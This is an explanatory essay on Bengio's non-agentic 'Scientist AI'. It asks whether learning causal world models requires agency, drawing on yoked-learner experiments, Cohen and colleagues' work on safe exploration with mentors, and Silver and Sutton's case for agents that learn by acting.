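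Restricting fast automated research to a few approved organisations might keep careless groups from running dangerous experiments, but it could also give the approved organisations a large lead over everyone else. Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than losing control of the AI itself.

Better information about accidents might show where human review is worthwhile. Lu and Bengio propose that organisations record failures and near misses in compatible formats and share them across borders, with protection for private and commercial information. If laboratories did this, regulators could compare how often reviewers in each field stopped a dangerous experiment. Companies may resist, because even an anonymous report could reveal their work to competitors.

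## Does relying on human experimenters concede that learning a world model needs agency?

In the human-run loop, people carry out the experiments, and people are agents. A critic could take this as an admission that nothing can learn how the world works without agency, and conclude that a non-agentic scientist was never possible. The full argument has six steps:

1. An adequate world model must answer questions about interventions, such as what a higher dose of a drug would do.
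2. Passive observation does not settle those questions.
3. Data about interventions come from actions.
4. Agents choose the informative actions.
5. Learning an adequate world model therefore takes agency somewhere.
6. The model itself must therefore be an agent.

The first five steps are roughly right for a Scientist AI, although most have exceptions. But it doesn't follow that the model must be an agent, because one party can learn from what another does.

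### How much agency does the evidence need?

Both of the Scientist AI's main uses require it to predict the effects of interventions. A guardrail has to estimate what would happen if an agent carried out a proposed action, and a research tool has to help people decide what to do. Some other uses of a model don't require this. For example, an astronomer can predict an eclipse without knowing what would happen if somebody moved the Moon.

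A good theory can sometimes predict how a change would affect an object without an experiment on that object. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, for example, the Earth would be on the verge of escaping, because its orbit is almost circular and a planet on a circular orbit moves at exactly the speed needed to escape a star half as massive. Nobody can test this, but the same law of gravity describes moons, comets and weights in a laboratory. Biology has few laws that apply so widely, so a result in one tissue is often of little use for predicting what happens in another.

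Interventions also happen without anyone trying to learn from them. In his 2023 post, Bengio counted both natural and human-made changes as interventions that causal theories can draw on. For example, children inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random, so a gene that raises cholesterol works somewhat like a trial that assigns people to high or low cholesterol. When a popular school admits pupils by lottery, the officials are acting to share out places fairly, but researchers can use the lottery to measure how much the school helps its pupils.

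Choosing an informative experiment doesn't require an agent. A coin flip can determine which patients get a drug, and a list of binary numbers can supply the plan for identifying the causes among 20 variables in five experiments. But choosing experiments without regard to the evidence can be slow. If only one of 1,000 possible experiments would distinguish two theories, picking at random without repeats would take about 500 attempts on average. A system that could calculate the expected information gain would pick the right one first.

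Somebody still had to build the laboratory and decide to toss the coin. Nearly every good dataset depends on agency in this sense, so the critic is right that learning an adequate world model takes agency somewhere. Bengio and colleagues can accept this because they made a narrower claim in 2025, that an AI can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. Bengio later told Wiblin, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, that his talks had focused on predictors without hidden goals, and that he could have explained better how these predictors fit into a world where people want agents.

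### Choosing, acting and learning

Even if learning a world model requires agency somewhere, the model itself must be an agent only if whoever learns from an experiment also has to choose it and carry it out. Drug trials routinely divide these jobs. A random number generator determines who gets the drug, nurses give it, and a statistician who never meets the patients estimates its effect.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who acts | Who learns |
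|---|---|---|---|
| Robot scientist | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Drug trial | Random number generator | Nurses | Statistician |
| AI that only reads | Earlier scientists | Earlier scientists | AI |
| Human-run loop | Generator proposes, people decide | People | Predictor |

The statistician is also an agent, with a career and opinions about the drug, but a simple program could calculate the same effect from the same records. An ideal learner would draw the same conclusions from the results whoever produced them, as with the engineer's trials of the two-component machine.

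Bengio and colleagues reject the possible objection that only something that acts can understand action. They argue that a scientist can model how agents, even people, behave without the model itself being an agent.

That leaves the critic with a weaker but more plausible conclusion, that a learner that doesn't act could learn about causes but would do it badly. Evidence about how people learn gives this some support.

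### What do people lose when somebody else chooses?

Psychologists use yoked learners to test whether choosing what to observe helps people learn. One participant chooses what to observe, and a second sees the same observations in the same order. If the first participant learns more, the advantage cannot come from better data.

Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, used this method in a task where people sorted objects into two categories. Dohnke and Russwinkel (2026) describe a variation in which people learn whether an antenna picks up channel 1 or channel 2. In the original experiment, the antennas differed in size and angle. Some participants designed the antennas they wanted to test, some received examples they had not chosen, and the yoked participants saw another person's choices. When size or angle alone determined the channel, people who designed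 their own tests learned better than their yoked partners. This advantage largely disappeared when the channel depended on both.

Markant and Gureckis attribute the difference to what each person is trying to find out. Suppose Anna thinks size determines the channel but isn't sure whether the cutoff is 5 or 7 centimetres, so she tests a 6-centimetre antenna to find out. Her yoked partner, Ben, thinks the angle determines it but isn't sure whether the cutoff is 30 or 60 degrees. If Anna's antenna is set at 80 degrees, both of Ben's theories predict the same channel, so he can't use the result to choose between them. A learner that kept all four theories in mind would learn as much from the test as if it had chosen the test itself.

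Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, list other possible benefits of control. Learners can concentrate on what they don't yet know and reach information that passive observation would never reveal, and they may remember the material better. Gureckis and Markant also warn that researchers don't understand well why control helps or where its benefits end. Better memory would matter little to a neural network that trains on every record. But a network that can represent only some of the plausible theories might have Ben's problem, because it would get less from data collected to test theories it had not considered.

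This counts against Bengio's 2023 design, in which the AI only reads. Such an AI would be a yoked learner in all of science. In the human-run loop, the AI still largely chooses the experiments, and people carry them out.

Part of the disadvantage returns when people pick from the generator's list. If a laboratory can run only two of 20 proposals and chooses the two that test its staff's favourite theory, the AI again learns from tests of somebody else's ideas. People may have good reasons for that choice, such as safety or cost, but the laboratory should at least see how much information it is giving up.

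MacDonald and Frank (2016) reproduced the advantage of choosing one's own examples, then tested whether it matters when the choosing happens. People who first received examples and then chose their own did better than people who began by choosing. A Scientist AI would follow the more successful order, since it would read the existing literature before proposing anything. But the people in these experiments learned simple categories in a short session, so the results can only suggest what might happen with a large network and a real science.

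### Why let somebody else explore?

Having people do the exploring may slow learning, but it also avoids a danger that Michael Cohen studied before he co-wrote the Scientist AI papers. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that are certain to act optimally in the long run in any computable environment. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated, assuming that no course of action in its real environment leads to near-perfect rewards forever.

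The agent is doomed because it must be optimal in every possible world. Suppose it presses a button ten times, gets nothing and never presses it again. Its experience is consistent with a world in which an eleventh press would bring perfect rewards forever, so stopping could be a terrible mistake. To rule out such mistakes in every possible world, it has to keep trying every sequence of actions in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. It can avoid destruction only by becoming unable to cause it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

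One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it and so never found out.

Two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore by seeking information. Such agents avoid known traps, but they first have to discover which actions lead to traps.

An agent can protect itself by giving up the guarantee of optimality. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either never gives a reward or gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. Under the probabilities in their example, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then no longer worth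 the lost reward, so the agent stops exploring, even though it might be wrong.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that lets a mentor explore for it. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. The amount to learn is limited, so the probability of handing over eventually falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor.

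Mentee's test environment was a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Across 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more reward on average than the mentor. It also earned more than three agents that explored for themselves and kept exploring until they fell into traps.

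Mentee beat its mentor here because it could return to a dispenser that the mentor had only wandered past. The theory doesn't guarantee such an improvement. If the best possible strategy earned 0.9 per step and the mentor earned 0.5, Mentee would be guaranteed only 0.5 per step in the long run. It could also walk into a trap while acting on its own, because only its exploration is safe.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, go further by making the agent cautious when it acts for itself. The agent considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. If two models cover that share, and one plan earns 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second while another earns 0.5 under both, the agent chooses the plan that earns 0.5.

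With enough pessimism, the agent will very probably never cause a new kind of event before the mentor does. This helps prevent accidents, but it is a problem for science, where the purpose is often to do something for the first time. In the long run, the agent again performs at least as well as the mentor, but the calculations are intractable in general.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that when mistakes are irreparable, any algorithm will in general either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable under ordinary conditions, an algorithm can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.

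*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to an agent that moves through an environment with infinitely many states and cannot undo its errors. The agent applies what it learns in one state to similar ones, and it asks questions less often over time. For example, if the total number of questions equalled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million.

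These results show that a learner can leave exploration to someone else and still become competent. But none of this work tests a learner that never acts. Mentee and related systems are agents with rewards, and most of them are meant to outgrow their mentors.

Unlike the people in the human-run loop, a mentor also chooses the actions. In Bengio's plan, the AI proposes experiments and people check them. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may never take a dangerous sequence of actions because it is too complex or unfamiliar to occur to them, yet fail to recognise the danger if shown it. AI proposals remove this accidental protection, but they also let the laboratory learn from experiments its staff would never have thought of.

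The case for human explorers is weaker in a closed laboratory. Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns environments where destruction remains possible, but a robot that ruins a dish of cells can start another. They compare safe exploration to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. A well-contained laboratory could similarly protect an automated experimenter, as long as the experiments stayed inside it.

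### The case for learning by acting

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, make the best-known case for learners that act. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI developers are running out of high-quality human data, and that the next large advances will come from agents that learn continuously from interacting with the world. The rewards could come from measurements such as a person's heart rate or carbon dioxide levels in the air, instead of from human judgements about which answers look good.

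Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then produced about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. They also warn that an AI trained to think like people will inherit their mistakes. An AI trained on the experts of 300 years ago would have explained physics in Newton's terms, and people got beyond Newton by testing new ideas against the world.

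The warning about inherited mistakes is a good objection to an AI that only reads, but a weaker one to the human-run loop, which also tests new ideas against the world. AlphaProof shows how much a system can gain from fast, reliable feedback, but its feedback came from software, so it doesn't show that a learner has to act in the physical world.

Silver and Sutton's agents would receive far more data than an AI that relies on human experimenters. A monitor that takes a person's heart rate every second produces 86,400 readings a day, and an agent could respond to each one. A human-run laboratory might add one batch of results every two weeks. Silver and Sutton accept that agents pursuing long-term goals by themselves would give people fewer chances to intervene. They also suggest that the time physical experiments take could slow AI that improves itself, so an agent acting for itself would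 still face some of the delays in the human-run loop.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, the forum post that considers causal knowledge impossible without actions or assumptions, also argues, more practically, that seeking out information as an agent tends to be the best way to do science. It concludes that Bengio's group will always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore, but offers no measurements to support this. Like Gwern's argument about agents, this one counts against the human-run loop mainly because people take time and may turn down good experiments.

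Bengio himself helped to develop a more specific argument for acting. Before a learner can ask which variables cause which, it needs to know what the variables are, and acting can help it find them. In *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), Valentin Thomas, Bengio and colleagues trained a learner to find features of its environment together with a way of acting on each one. The learner did well if it could change one feature while leaving the others alone:

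selectivity = change in the chosen feature / total change in all the features

Suppose a learner receives readings from a lamp and a heater. The two readings vary independently and follow bell curves with the same spread. Their sum and difference then also vary independently and follow bell curves. A learner that only watched would have no statistical reason to treat the lamp and the heater as the basic variables instead of the sum and the difference.

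If the learner's features are the lamp and the heater, pressing the lamp's switch changes only one of them, and the selectivity is 1. If its features are their sum and difference, pressing the switch changes both by the same amount, and the selectivity is 1/2. Training would therefore favour separate features for the lamp and the heater, without any external reward. The method can find only things the learner can control. Thomas and colleagues tested it in simple simulated environments.

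The learner doesn't have to press the switch itself, because a log of which switch somebody pressed and what changed would give the same two scores. In the 2017 method, though, the features and the actions develop together, so each new guess about a feature gives the learner something else to try. People could run those trials, but a learner that needed thousands of small ones would wait a long time for people to finish them.

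A Scientist AI would begin with much better variables than a learner that knows nothing, because it would express its theories in human language. Words such as "temperature" and "gene" reflect many earlier experiments. Bengio and colleagues also expect the preference for short theories to favour clearly separated causes, especially when the data include interventions. Existing language will help least in a new field, where scientists may not yet have words for the things that matter. An experiment generator can't propose changing a variable that the system can't describe, while a person handling the materials might notice it by accident.

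### When is uncertainty a good enough answer?

The general reply from Bengio's group to worries about missing experiments is that the gaps should show up as uncertainty. This is enough only if the system's hypotheses include the theories that matter and people can tolerate the consequences of staying uncertain.

The 2026 safety paper assumes that at least one of the theories the system could consider is a correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that theories can be any length and can use ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, so the system could express every known scientific model. But the system may not find every theory it could express.

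Their 2025 paper compares the search for theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. Reasoning and luck may turn up many of them, but only visiting every point on the map could guarantee finding them all. If the data support two theories of a drug equally, and one predicts no liver damage while the other predicts it in 40% of patients, the Predictor should report a risk of 20%. But if the system never generated the second theory, it will report zero.

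More computing power could correct that error, because the existing data already support the missing theory. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of doubt computational uncertainty, as distinct from doubt that only new data can reduce. They also suggest giving the system every theory scientists have already proposed, so that it doesn't overlook a known one. That would not help with a theory nobody has thought of, and the system's reported uncertainty would then be too low.

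Even a perfectly calibrated answer can lead to worse outcomes if nobody runs the experiment. Suppose the standard treatment for a disease helps 60 of every 100 patients. A new drug would help 80 if one theory is true and 20 if the other is, and the two theories are equally probable. The new drug would help 50 on average, so a doctor should keep using the standard treatment. The Predictor's uncertainty is useful here, because a system certain of the first theory would have recommended the new drug.

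A trial that showed which theory was true would let the doctor use the new drug if it helped 80 patients in every 100 and the standard treatment otherwise. She would then help 70 on average, so ten more patients would recover than without the trial. If the standard treatment already helped 85, she would use it whichever theory was true, and the trial would not change her decision.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues recommend that the system withhold its answer when uncertainty is large and safety is at stake. That works for a guardrail if little is lost by refusing an action. In the example with the new drug, withholding the answer would protect patients from a risky decision, but the extra ten would recover only if somebody ran the trial.
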